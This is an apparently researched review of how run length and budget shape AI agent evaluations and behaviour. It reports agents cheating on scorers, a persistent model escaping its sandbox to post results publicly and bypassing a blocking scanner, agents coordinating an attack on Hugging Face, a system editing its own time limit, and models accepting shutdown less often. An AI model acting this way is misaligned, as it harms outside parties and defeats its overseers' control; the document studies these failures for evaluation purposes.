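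Each way of scoring a cheating run has a bias. Counting it as a failure treats the model as unable to do the task, although it might have succeeded honestly if the exploit had not existed. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving it out would be fair if cheating were spread evenly over the tasks, but this left several of METR's informative long tasks with no data, which is why the upper end of the interval is equivalent to more than five years of full-time work.

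The same choice can change how steeply a success curve rises with budget. Suppose an agent with a small budget solves 40% of tasks honestly and cheats on another 2%. With a large budget, it solves 50% honestly and cheats on 15%.

| How the evaluator counts cheating | Success, small budget | Success, large budget | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
| Leaves it out | 41% | 59% | 18 points |
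| As success | 42% | 65% | 23 points |

An evaluator who never checks for cheating would see only the last row of the table and conclude that the larger budget added more than twice as much ability as it did. The token-budget experiment by McFadyen and colleagues has this weakness, since it reports no check for cheating. If agents cheat early under any budget, as Ghosh's did, cheating raises the whole curve and barely changes its slope. But if a larger budget lets agents replace early cheats with honest solutions, the curve understates the gain.

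On some tasks, models may pass only by cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) examined many models on 23 medium-difficulty cybersecurity tasks, and on five of them, every pass in the baseline condition was a cheat. A curve of passes against budget for those tasks would show only how much budget the models need to cheat.

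## Unauthorized and risky actions in long runs and under tight limits

The effects of reward hacking are often limited to the task, but unauthorized actions can affect people who have nothing to do with it. A larger budget could make these actions more common by giving an agent time to get past obstacles. It could also make them less common, because an agent with enough time to finish properly has less reason to take a forbidden shortcut.

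### A model that kept trying

In July 2026, OpenAI described lessons from a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. About two months earlier, it had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI allowed only limited, monitored internal use, but the model still did things that the company's existing safety tests hadn't caught.

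OpenAI runs its agents in a sandbox, an environment that limits what they can access. When earlier models ran into one of these limits, they stopped and returned to the user. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

One case occurred during an internal evaluation based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The agent found a better way to lower the learning rate, the setting that controls how much each training step changes the model. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but under the contest's instructions, entrants submit results to a public code repository on GitHub. The agent followed the contest's instructions, getting around the restrictions on outside access to publish its result.

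The agent took about an hour to find a weakness in the sandbox. OpenAI writes that earlier models were less persistent, found no weakness and gave up on the GitHub submission. Apparently they had also tried to submit there despite the instruction to use only Slack. The new model may therefore have succeeded because it was more persistent or better at finding weaknesses, not because it was more willing to ignore that instruction. An evaluator who counted only successful submissions would have recorded the earlier models as following the instruction.

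OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record entries cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. The leak did no obvious damage, but OpenAI couldn't undo it.

In another case, the agent noticed that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to its problem, and it tried to retrieve them from the evaluation's servers. An automatic scanner blocked the first attempt, so the agent found a way around it. The agent said what it was doing, both to the user and in its reasoning.

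OpenAI concluded that checking each action separately isn't enough for long runs. Every step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something the user would never have approved.

OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the incidents into new evaluations. It also trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions without permission and added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it, then restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct. OpenAI judged everything the safeguards missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the agent tried without good reason to connect to other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it took effect.

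OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. It gave no rates, so readers can't tell how common such incidents were before the changes or how much they declined.

### More steps, a higher rate or a different model

OpenAI's explanation is that persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions. This is true even if every step carries the same small risk. But the risk per step may also rise during a run, or the new model may be more inclined to break rules from the first step.

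Suppose an older model takes one forbidden action per 10,000 steps and its runs average 50 steps, while a newer model takes two per 10,000 and its runs average 500 steps. The expected number of forbidden actions per run rises 20-fold, from 0.005 to 0.1, because runs are 10 times as long and the rate per step is twice as high.

To explain the higher rate, an analyst could check the rate in the newer model's first 50 steps. If it is still one per 10,000, something changes later in the run. If it is already two per 10,000, the model itself behaves differently.

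OpenAI reports that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. After the company trained the model to remember them better, the model "remained aligned through longer rollouts". OpenAI doesn't say how large the improvement was, but the result suggests that developers can reduce the risk from forgotten instructions without shortening runs.

*Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes how an agent can become less likely to follow an instruction as a run gets longer. An operator tells an agent that controls a robot arm to avoid an obstacle, but the arm doesn't get close to the obstacle until hundreds of steps later. By then, the instruction is near the start of a context of tens of thousands of tokens. The paper cites earlier research in which language models followed instructions less reliably as their inputs grew, and in which even trained safety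 behavior weakened in very long contexts. Its solution is to store the obstacle's position outside the conversation and check the route before the arm moves.

If forgetting causes the violations, repeating the rule late in a run should bring the violation rate back down to its early level. Forgetting might have contributed to the NanoGPT case, where the agent had two conflicting sets of instructions. It doesn't explain the scanner case, because the agent wrote that it was getting around the scanner.

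Training may also have taught the new model to persist. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares versions of a command-line agent trained on examples of different maximum lengths. On a task that uses the text editor Vim, the version trained with the 8K limit succeeded in five of eight attempts and averaged 13.0 episodes (the paper's unit of run length) per run. The 16K version succeeded in three of eight and averaged 23.1 episodes.

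On a simple web-scraping task, the 16K version often wrote a working script, noticed a small formatting flaw, and then either repeated the same corrections or introduced an error that broke the script. The same persistence helped on tasks where the agent had to recover from mistakes. The results show that training can make an agent keep going when it would do better to stop, but eight attempts are too few to compare success rates reliably, and the agent took no forbidden actions.

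OpenAI's comparison changes both the model and the length of the run, so it can't isolate the effect of the budget. It would help to test the new model with a short cap, and to test an earlier model by telling it to continue after it reached an obstacle. A half-hour cap would probably have prevented the GitHub submission, because the new model needed an hour to find a way out.

If OpenAI's description is accurate, the earlier models stopped on their own when they met an obstacle, so raising their cap would probably have changed little. The successor that OpenAI then built often lacked this restraint.

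### Measuring violations by run length

Rates of unauthorized action at each stage of a run would help separate these explanations, but a benchmark's runs can be too short to provide them. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tests whether agents stay within the permission a user gave them, using four model families and three harnesses. It limits each run to five minutes and 35 turns. According to the paper, runs this short may miss failures that emerge over days, across repeated sessions or after long chains of delegation.

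The agent in the NanoGPT case needed about 12 times that time limit to find a weakness, so a low violation rate in a five-minute test is only weak evidence about much longer runs. That rate could still serve as the baseline in a study that measures the same agents later in a run.

SpecBench, the benchmark of programs written from scratch, offers indirect evidence. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden test scores grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the reference program's length, which they used to measure the size of the agent's task. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for programs over 25,000 lines.

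Program length explained only about a fifth of the variation in this analysis, and it describes the task rather than how long the agent worked. A gap between test scores can also come from poor engineering, so these figures don't show how often agents took unauthorized actions.

Even a direct count of violations by run length could mislead, because it wouldn't show whether the length caused the violations. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) shows the same problem with failures on coding tasks. For every agent in the study, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14.0% to 111.9%, but hard tasks had produced both the long runs and many of the failures. On 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, the successful runs were 10.0% longer on average.

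Violations could show the same pattern, because hard tasks may also present more obstacles, and each one could lead an agent to break a rule. A fair test would compare runs of the same task and record how many obstacles each agent met.

### Days-long runs in the Hugging Face incident

In a much larger incident in July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation was ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a program. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined what the agents did and why. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used AI agents to analyze about 1,300 records of runs.

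OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. METR estimates that this model powered about 95% of the agents involved. Nearly all the others used GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its cyber misuse filters switched off. The incident therefore isn't a good basis for estimating how often ordinary users would see such behavior.

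OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents with budgets of different sizes, and many ran for several days. It meant to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. The attack on Hugging Face began more than two days after the main message board appeared. Long runs gave the agents time to organize, but a shorter cap on each run might not have prevented the attack, because agents passed notes to others before their own runs ended and newly launched agents could continue the work.

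The agents were mostly trying to pass their evaluation. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. Many agents concluded that their own task was impossible and then looked for a way to deceive the automated scorer. METR analyzed 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and found that 97 were seeking information about the scorer or access to it. This was the main motive for about 60, while about 30 were mainly seeking solutions or records of other agents' runs. A language model assigned these motives, and the investigators didn't have time to check its work in detail.

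Around 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board took part in the attack. Some of the other 500 or so had probably finished their runs before it began, so they can't all be counted as refusals. Of the 533 agents that were on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined. METR describes one agent that decided not to join because it recognized the activity as malicious. Another kept going but avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. Such concerns rarely changed what the agents did.

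Early on July 12, a large share of the runs ended at the same moment, including those of the most important coordinators. METR thinks something outside the agents stopped these runs before their budgets ran out. Activity on the message board then fell sharply. METR also links the decline to a lack of results that would help the agents deceive the scorer. One coordinator had already appeared to lose interest when it found no connection between Hugging Face and its task. This suggests that the agents were pursuing a score rather than attacking for its own sake.

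Agents also considered how much budget they had left. A large budget encouraged ambitious unauthorized projects, and one of the attack's main coordinators reasoned that it had a large budget and could help other agents. Some agents acted as recruiters, looking for others with little budget left and pressing them to run experiments that could ruin the recruits' own tasks. Agents near the end of their runs had less to lose, which made some of them more willing to take risks.

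### PropensityBench

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether pressure leads agents to break rules. In each of its 979 scenarios, an agent can complete its task with either a safe tool or a harmful one. The instructions forbid the harmful tool and describe the damage it would cause. The scenarios cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical hazards, and self-proliferation, which includes an AI system copying itself or acquiring resources without permission. All the tools are simulated.

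The safe tool returns an error even when the agent uses it correctly, and the agent learns that the fault is in the software behind the tool. The agent can gather information, try again or send a message, but only the harmful tool will complete the task.

The harness then adds pressure. Each type of pressure has a series of 12 messages that grow steadily more intense and come from increasingly senior senders. The agent has up to 12 turns at each level. The run ends when the agent uses the harmful tool or when all the pressure levels have passed.

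Each scenario has six versions, for a total of 5,874 tasks. One version uses time pressure and another uses a shortage of resources. The others involve money, self-preservation, gaining power and the agent's awareness of being evaluated.

Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score on the study's measure of how often a model chooses the harmful tool, at 79.0%, and OpenAI's o3 had the lowest. Every model chose the harmful tool significantly more often under high pressure than without pressure, and all six types of pressure had an effect.

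When Sehwag and colleagues gave the harmful tools harmless-sounding names, o4-mini's score also rose, from 15.8% to 59.3%, although the tools' functions and the warnings about them stayed the same. An agent may therefore recognize an action as forbidden mainly from its label. They call this "shallow alignment".

### What the pressure measures

PropensityBench applies time pressure through messages, which change what the agent believes about its budget but not the actual cap. An agent that refuses the harmful tool gets more turns, while the messages become more urgent. If it keeps refusing through all 12 messages, its run can exceed 100 turns.

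As a result, the test increases the pressure and the length of the run together. Sehwag and colleagues describe it as measuring the effects of both repeated failure and outside pressure. An agent with a constant 5% chance of using the harmful tool at each level, however urgent the message, would use it in 46% of runs by the end of 12 levels. A researcher could separate the effect of pressure from that of run length by sending the same number of neutral messages to another group of agents and comparing the results.

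The agents in PropensityBench also can't end a run by reporting that the safe tool is broken. On Zhong and colleagues' impossible coding tasks, GPT-5 cheated far less when it could stop and ask for human help. Some of the PropensityBench agents might also have stopped if the harness had allowed it.

The test is still a useful model of workplaces where a manager keeps demanding a result while the approved method is failing. It gives weaker evidence about how agents behave under an ordinary budget cap, where the run ends without any angry messages.

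Roth and colleagues' Wordle games are a closer match for an ordinary cap, because most models opened the hidden answer file more often when they had fewer guesses. Cognition's coding agent only hurried its work when it estimated that its context window was nearly full.

### Changing the time limit

An agent under a tight limit may try to remove the limit instead of taking a shortcut. An early example came from The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced in 2024. The system uses language models to run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them.

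Slashdot's *Research AI Model Unexpectedly Modified Its Own Code To Extend Runtime*, which quotes a report by Ars Technica, describes two incidents during testing. In one, the system's experiments reached the time limit, and it tried to change the code to extend the limit instead of trying to make the experiments faster. In the other, the system edited a script so that it kept restarting itself.

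*Danger, AI Scientist, Danger*, a commentary on the project, quotes more detail from Sakana's paper. The system tried to extend the time limit in several cases. The script that restarted itself created more and more processes until someone intervened manually. In another run, the system saved a copy of its progress after every update and used nearly a terabyte of storage. Sakana also acknowledged in the paper that the code ran with minimal sandboxing.

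These attempts may not have been deliberate disobedience. The system's job included editing experiment code, and a programmer may reasonably extend the time limit when an experiment times out. If the limit was in code the system was allowed to edit, and nobody had told it to leave the limit alone, the system may not have treated it as a rule. An agent that bypasses a limit it has been told to respect is a clearer case of unauthorized action.

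For the same reason, the incidents don't show that the system was trying to run for as long as possible. It may only have been trying to finish its experiment. A higher time limit might have removed the reason for the change, if the experiment would eventually have ended. It would not have helped with the script that restarted itself, because the script would have been able to use up more of the computer's resources.

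If an agent can edit its own limit, a run that continues past the original cap doesn't show what the agent would do with a larger authorized budget. Evaluators should enforce the cap from outside the agent's environment and record any attempt to change it.

### Which risks a larger budget would raise or lower

Higher budgets are most likely to increase violations that take a long time to carry out. These include searching for a weakness in a sandbox, splitting a forbidden goal into steps that each look harmless, and coordinating with other agents. In a longer run, an agent also has more time to lose track of an early instruction, and a faulty process can use more resources.

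A larger budget should reduce violations that agents commit because they can't finish properly in time. An agent that expects to succeed by the approved method has less reason to extend its time limit, open an answer file or take big risks near the end of its run. A higher cap would probably make little difference to violations that happen within a few steps, such as the early cheating that Ghosh observed on programming tasks.

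The overall effect depends heavily on whether more time lets the agent succeed honestly. The next table uses invented figures for 100 tasks that an agent could complete with enough time. It assumes that violations occur only in runs that don't reach an honest solution, and that longer runs give the agent more chances to commit them.

| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that succeed honestly | 40 | 80 |
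| Other runs | 60 | 20 |
| Share of other runs with a violation | 10% | 25% |
| Runs with a violation | 6 | 5 |

Total violations fall slightly, although a run that can't succeed honestly becomes two and a half times as likely to contain one. If all 100 tasks were impossible, the same rates would raise violations from 10 to 25. If 35 of the 100 were impossible, close to the share in ExploitGym, violations would rise from about 7 to 12.

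Larger budgets could therefore seem to make agents safer if an evaluator tests only solvable tasks, and less safe if the evaluator tests only impossible ones. Real assignments include both kinds, and operators often don't know in advance whether a task is solvable.

Operators could also try to relieve the pressure by announcing a generous budget and enforcing a lower cap, much as Cognition did when it gave its agent the larger context window but capped its use. This might prevent rash behavior near the limit, but it could leave tasks unfinished when the harness ends the run without warning. The agents in the Hugging Face incident also sometimes treated a large remaining budget as a reason to take on wider unauthorized projects, so announcing a generous budget could encourage the same behavior.

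## Drift and incoherence in long runs as a rival explanation

An agent that behaves well for 50 steps and then does something extreme may have had a drive that a smaller budget would have kept hidden. It may instead be degrading, in which case the extreme behavior is a malfunction. Raising the budget could lead to extreme behavior in either case.

### A simple business over a long run

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents a simulated vending machine to manage. Each agent started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day, and had to order stock by email, fill the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Each model made five runs of up to 2,000 messages, and most runs used about 25 million tokens. The model saw only the latest 30,000 tokens at each call, but it could save notes in databases. The score was the agent's net worth at the end.

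| Manager | Average net worth | Lowest net worth | Share of run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| One human, five hours | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

The agents generally became less active over time. Part of the decline in average tool use comes from runs that had already ended, but o3-mini also spent long periods doing little except waiting for the next day. A released drive to make money should have made the agents more active.

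Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run looks more alarming. The agent thought its orders had arrived when they hadn't, so it couldn't stock the machine. It sent urgent emails to executives, announced that it was closing the business, and tried to contact the FBI when the $2 fee kept coming out of its account. These actions followed from its false belief about the orders and produced no sales. The harness also contributed by prompting the agent to continue whenever it stopped using tools, so closing the business did not end the run.

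Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the failures and when the context window filled up, so memory limits don't seem to explain them.

These are old models, and the benchmark has later versions. According to *AutoVend* (2026), Vending-Bench 2 covers a simulated year, and in its Arena several agents compete, each with one machine. Agents still sometimes drift on simple long jobs. *ReLiveGym* (2026) describes a Claude Haiku agent that had to deliver a daily digest. It worked normally for a week and then slept for three weeks.

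### Balancing two goals, then pushing one

An agent that goes quiet is easy to classify as degraded. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, found something closer to a released drive. They tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini on four tasks, with ten runs of 100 steps per model:

- harvest a resource that regrows, without depleting it;
- keep one level near a target while it fluctuates at random;
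- keep two such levels near their targets;
- increase two totals together, with at most 10 units to divide between them at each step.

At every step, the model produced one or two numbers. It received the rules, the full history and a separate reward for each objective.

Both models mostly succeeded with a single level. With two objectives, they often started well and then pushed one of them far too high. In one run, GPT-4o mini had to keep two levels near 100. From step 31, it raised its consumption of the second resource by 5 units at a time, with a few interruptions, until it was consuming 325 units at step 99. The second level was then almost 11,000 above its target.

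Claude 3.5 Haiku did something similar when it had to increase two totals together. From step 11 to step 100, it gave all 10 units to the first total, which ended at 1,076 while the second stayed at 154. An explicit hint about balance made such failures less common but didn't eliminate them.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that the models weren't simply becoming incoherent, because the failures followed patterns resembling those of an optimizer with a single goal and no limit. In a post about the work, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta add that models usually don't recover once they switch to this behavior.

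The paper shows selected runs and gives no failure rates, though it reports that some runs succeeded to the end. Both models are small and date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current agents.

### Whether repetition could look like a goal

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that a model may come to predict its next action from its recent actions instead of from the instructions. A very simple rule of this kind is

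next action = last action + (last action − the one before it)

After 15 and 20, the rule gives 25, then 30, then 35. If the last two actions were the same, it repeats that action forever. The rule has no goal, yet it could produce both an accelerating runaway and an endless series of tens.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's run shows how such a pattern might begin. The first total started 10 units behind the second, so it made sense to shift units toward it. The agent gave the first total one more unit at each step than at the last, going from 4 units at step 3 to 8 at step 7, when the totals were almost equal at 149 and 151. There was no longer a reason to keep shifting units, but the agent then gave the first total 9 units, and then 10.

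Other details fit repetition better than maximization. The task with two levels set no upper limit on consumption, so an agent maximizing consumption could have entered a million at once. GPT-4o mini instead raised its entries in steps of 5. In the same run, it kept correcting the first level when that level dropped, so it wasn't devoting everything to the second.

On the harvesting task, GPT-4o mini settled into taking 2, 3 and 4 units in turn and was still doing so at step 100, by which point the resource was at its maximum of 20. According to the task's growth formula, the agent could have taken 5 units at every step without reducing the resource, so a maximizer would have taken more than GPT-4o mini's average of 3.

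Repetition doesn't fully explain the failures, because the models rarely failed when they managed a single level, even though they also saw their full history there. A later abstract of *BioBlue* favors the repetition hypothesis but leaves open why the problem appears only with several objectives. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's run, the two explanations predict the same actions after step 11, because an agent optimizing only the first total would also give it all 10 units every time.

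### Splitting errors into bias and variance

A different approach is to run the same task many times and see whether the agent goes wrong in the same way. Statisticians split the average squared error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between an agent's average result and the target. Variance is the average squared distance between each result and that average. Suppose an operator asks two agents to order 100 cans, and each agent does the task four times.

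| Agent | Orders | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Variance as share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistently wrong | 108, 112, 108, 112 | 110 | 100 | 4 | 104 | 4% |
| More variable | 92, 112, 92, 112 | 102 | 4 | 100 | 104 | 96% |

Both agents' orders are off by either 8 or 12 cans every time, so their errors are the same size. The consistent agent always orders too many, as it would if it had a goal of its own, such as keeping the machine full. The variable agent sometimes orders too many and sometimes too few.

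Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) call the last column "error-incoherence" in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They measured it for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, SWE-bench software repairs, and questions about AI safety. The models generally attempted each question at least 30 times. For multiple-choice answers, the researchers mainly used a version of the split based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and other versions gave similar results.

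Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Those questions were also harder, so Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median had clearly higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

Long attempts may be less coherent because a confused model takes longer, rather than because a larger budget makes it confused. When the researchers raised the reasoning budget on the science questions, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

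One experiment tracked error step by step in small models trained to imitate a program that moves toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the models took more steps, a growing share of their error came from variance. Making the models larger reduced bias faster than variance, so they apparently learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to move toward it consistently.

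Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for models trained on badly specified objectives, where bias could come to dominate as models improve. They didn't test that case, because their tasks had clear right answers.

High bias doesn't prove that the agent has a goal either. On the software repairs, the measure is based on which tests the agent's code passes. If the code passes a test in a fraction p of runs, the error for that test is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so variance makes up a fraction p of the error. A test that the agent never passes (p = 0) therefore counts as pure bias, even if the agent fails only because it lacks the skill.

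### Single-minded in one run, unpredictable across runs

Pihlakas and Kuriakose report that models lock onto a single objective within a run, while Hägele and colleagues report that errors become less consistent across repeated attempts. Both findings can be true, because an agent can pursue one objective in every run and still be unpredictable if that objective differs each time.

Pihlakas and colleagues report in their post that failures begin at different steps in different runs, and that the agent may fix on either objective. They inspected runs one by one because averages would have hidden this pattern.

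Two of the printed runs show how large the effect can be. The Claude 3.5 Haiku run ended with totals of 1,076 and 154, and one GPT-4o mini run ended with 125 and 1,105. Perfect balance would have been 615 each. If a single model had produced both runs, its first total would have averaged about 600, close to the target. Variance would account for 99.9% of the error, even though each run looks like that of a determined maximizer.

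The split between bias and variance depends on the task. Suppose an agent has to keep two levels on target. In half of its runs, it pushes the first level 200 too high and keeps the second on target, and in the other half it does the reverse. Each level is then 100 too high on average, and bias and variance each make up half of the mean squared error. The bias appears because both kinds of failure raise a level above its target.

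If the agent's chosen objective varies, a stable hidden drive toward one objective is an unlikely explanation, though a general tendency to push some objective too far remains possible. The difference may not matter much to an operator at the time, because an agent that orders 11,000 units too many does the same damage whether or not it would do so again.

### Consistent mistakes from longer reasoning

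Longer reasoning can also lead a model to make consistent errors. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on tasks designed to reveal this. In the simplest task, the model must count the fruits in a prompt that lists an apple and an orange along with irrelevant mathematics or computer code.

Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4 correctly answered almost every question that contained distracting mathematics or code. With long reasoning, its accuracy dropped to 85–90% when the distraction was mathematics and to about 80% when it was code. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest attempts to 30% on its longest when the prompt contained five mathematical distractions.

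In another task, the models predicted students' grades from their habits. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, it relied less on study hours, which were the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. This systematic error largely disappeared when the prompt included examples of real students and their grades.

On logic puzzles, the longest attempts were often unfocused, with the model testing every possibility and doubting its own deductions. When the models chose how long to reason, accuracy fell consistently as reasoning got longer. When the prompt set the budget, the results were mixed. Claude Opus 4, for example, lost accuracy at medium lengths but regained it at longer ones. The length a model chooses therefore predicts lower accuracy better than the length it is assigned, as was also the case for error-incoherence.

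In the same study, the share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being shut down fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning budget grew. This could look like a drive for self-preservation released by the larger budget, but o3's share rose from 72% to 76%, and DeepSeek R1's hardly changed. Gema and colleagues chose this task from a larger set because its trend was clear, and most of the other safety tasks showed flat or noisy results. Sonnet 4 also often questioned whether its stated preference was real. The task measures what a model writes about shutdown, which may differ from what an agent would do to avoid it.

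The researchers built these tasks to find declines, and they found none on standard arithmetic tests. Newer agents also don't always get worse with time. All six models scored higher on Cole and colleagues' engineering tasks when given more hours.

### Drifting away from an assigned goal

Degradation might also affect the goal itself. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues had agents manage a simulated stock portfolio for 30 quarters. They told each agent to either maximize profit or minimize emissions, while news articles and stakeholder emails pushed it toward the other goal. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 runs per condition.

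The drift score compares the share of available money the agent put into stocks suited to its assigned goal under pressure with the share in a baseline run without pressure. If the share was 80% in the baseline and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2 out of a maximum of 1.

When the goal was stated plainly, agents with the profit goal had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents with the emissions goal had drift scores between 0.25 and 0.37. The agents drifted away from profit more than toward it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that long runs bring out a hidden drive to make money. The drift could still reflect some other preference from training, such as concern for the environment.

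Stating the goal more emphatically significantly reduced drift in all cases. In the hardest setting, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens. Long runs therefore do not inevitably cause drift, even in a model from 2024.

In another version, the agent first pursued a temporary goal, such as building up profits, and then had to return to its main one. Agents drifted more after longer temporary phases. They may have adopted the temporary goal as their own, which is the possibility Arike and colleagues set out to study. But a longer phase also fills the context with more trades that serve the temporary goal, and a model that repeats itself would keep making them. The researchers link goal drift to a growing tendency to match patterns as the context gets longer, which favors repetition as the explanation.

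### Telling release from degradation

Three tests could separate the two explanations, though none is decisive by itself.

| Test | Released drive | Degradation |
|---|---|---|
| Do late actions serve the supposed goal efficiently? | Yes, as well as the agent's ability allows | No, they repeat, undo earlier work or fall far short of what was possible |
| Does the behavior recur in repeated runs? | Yes, with the same goal | Often not, or the goal depends on earlier events in the run |
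| Does clearing the context restore the earlier behavior? | No | Yes, if the accumulated context caused the problem |

To apply the efficiency test, an analyst has to score late actions against both the assigned goal and the goal the agent supposedly has. In the last step of Claude 3.5 Haiku's run, 10 more units added less than one point, while the imbalance subtracted 460. That step did great harm to the assigned task, but it suits an agent whose only goal is to increase the first total. GPT-4o mini's slow increase in steps of 5 serves neither the assigned goal nor unlimited consumption.

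Repeating the same action usually serves no goal well. In *BixBench3* (2026), which tests agents on research projects in computational biology, a language model labeled how attempts failed. Agents got stuck in retry loops about 2.2 times as often in the lowest-scoring attempts as in all attempts, and never in the 65 best. Harder tasks may have caused both the loops and the low scores.

A drive should recur in most runs, but so would a consistent defect, such as Claude Opus 4's tendency to be distracted by irrelevant mathematics. In the three homeostasis runaways by GPT-4o mini that the paper prints, the second level ran away every time. If that held across all runs, the cause might simply be the order of the numbers in the prompt. Swapping them would show whether the runaway depends on the objective itself or on its position.

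The Hugging Face attack looks different from these failures because nearly all of the agents whose motives METR analyzed had the same goal. Random breakdown is unlikely to produce a shared goal, although the agents exchanged messages, so their runs were not independent. The attack can also be explained without a newly released drive, since the agents had been trying to pass the evaluation from the beginning.

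For the third test, an experimenter could stop a run after the behavior changes and give the current state to a fresh copy of the model without the earlier messages. The tasks by Pihlakas and Kuriakose suit this test because an agent can act correctly from the current numbers alone. If the fresh copy balances the two objectives again, something in the history caused the change.

A second group of runs should keep their history and receive the original instructions again, to test whether the agent had only forgotten them, as OpenAI's long-running model sometimes did. Saved notes should be handled separately, because an agent that reads its old plans after the reset hasn't started from scratch.

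A successful reset would not rule out one form of the release hypothesis. The agent might form a new goal during the run and hold it only in its context, so that clearing the context removes both the goal and any repetitive pattern. To separate the two explanations, the experimenter can give a fresh agent a short invented history that contains the pattern, such as orders of 15, 20 and 25 units, but no plan or reasoning. If the agent continues with 30 and 35 while the level is already too high, the pattern is enough to start a runaway without a long run or a new goal.
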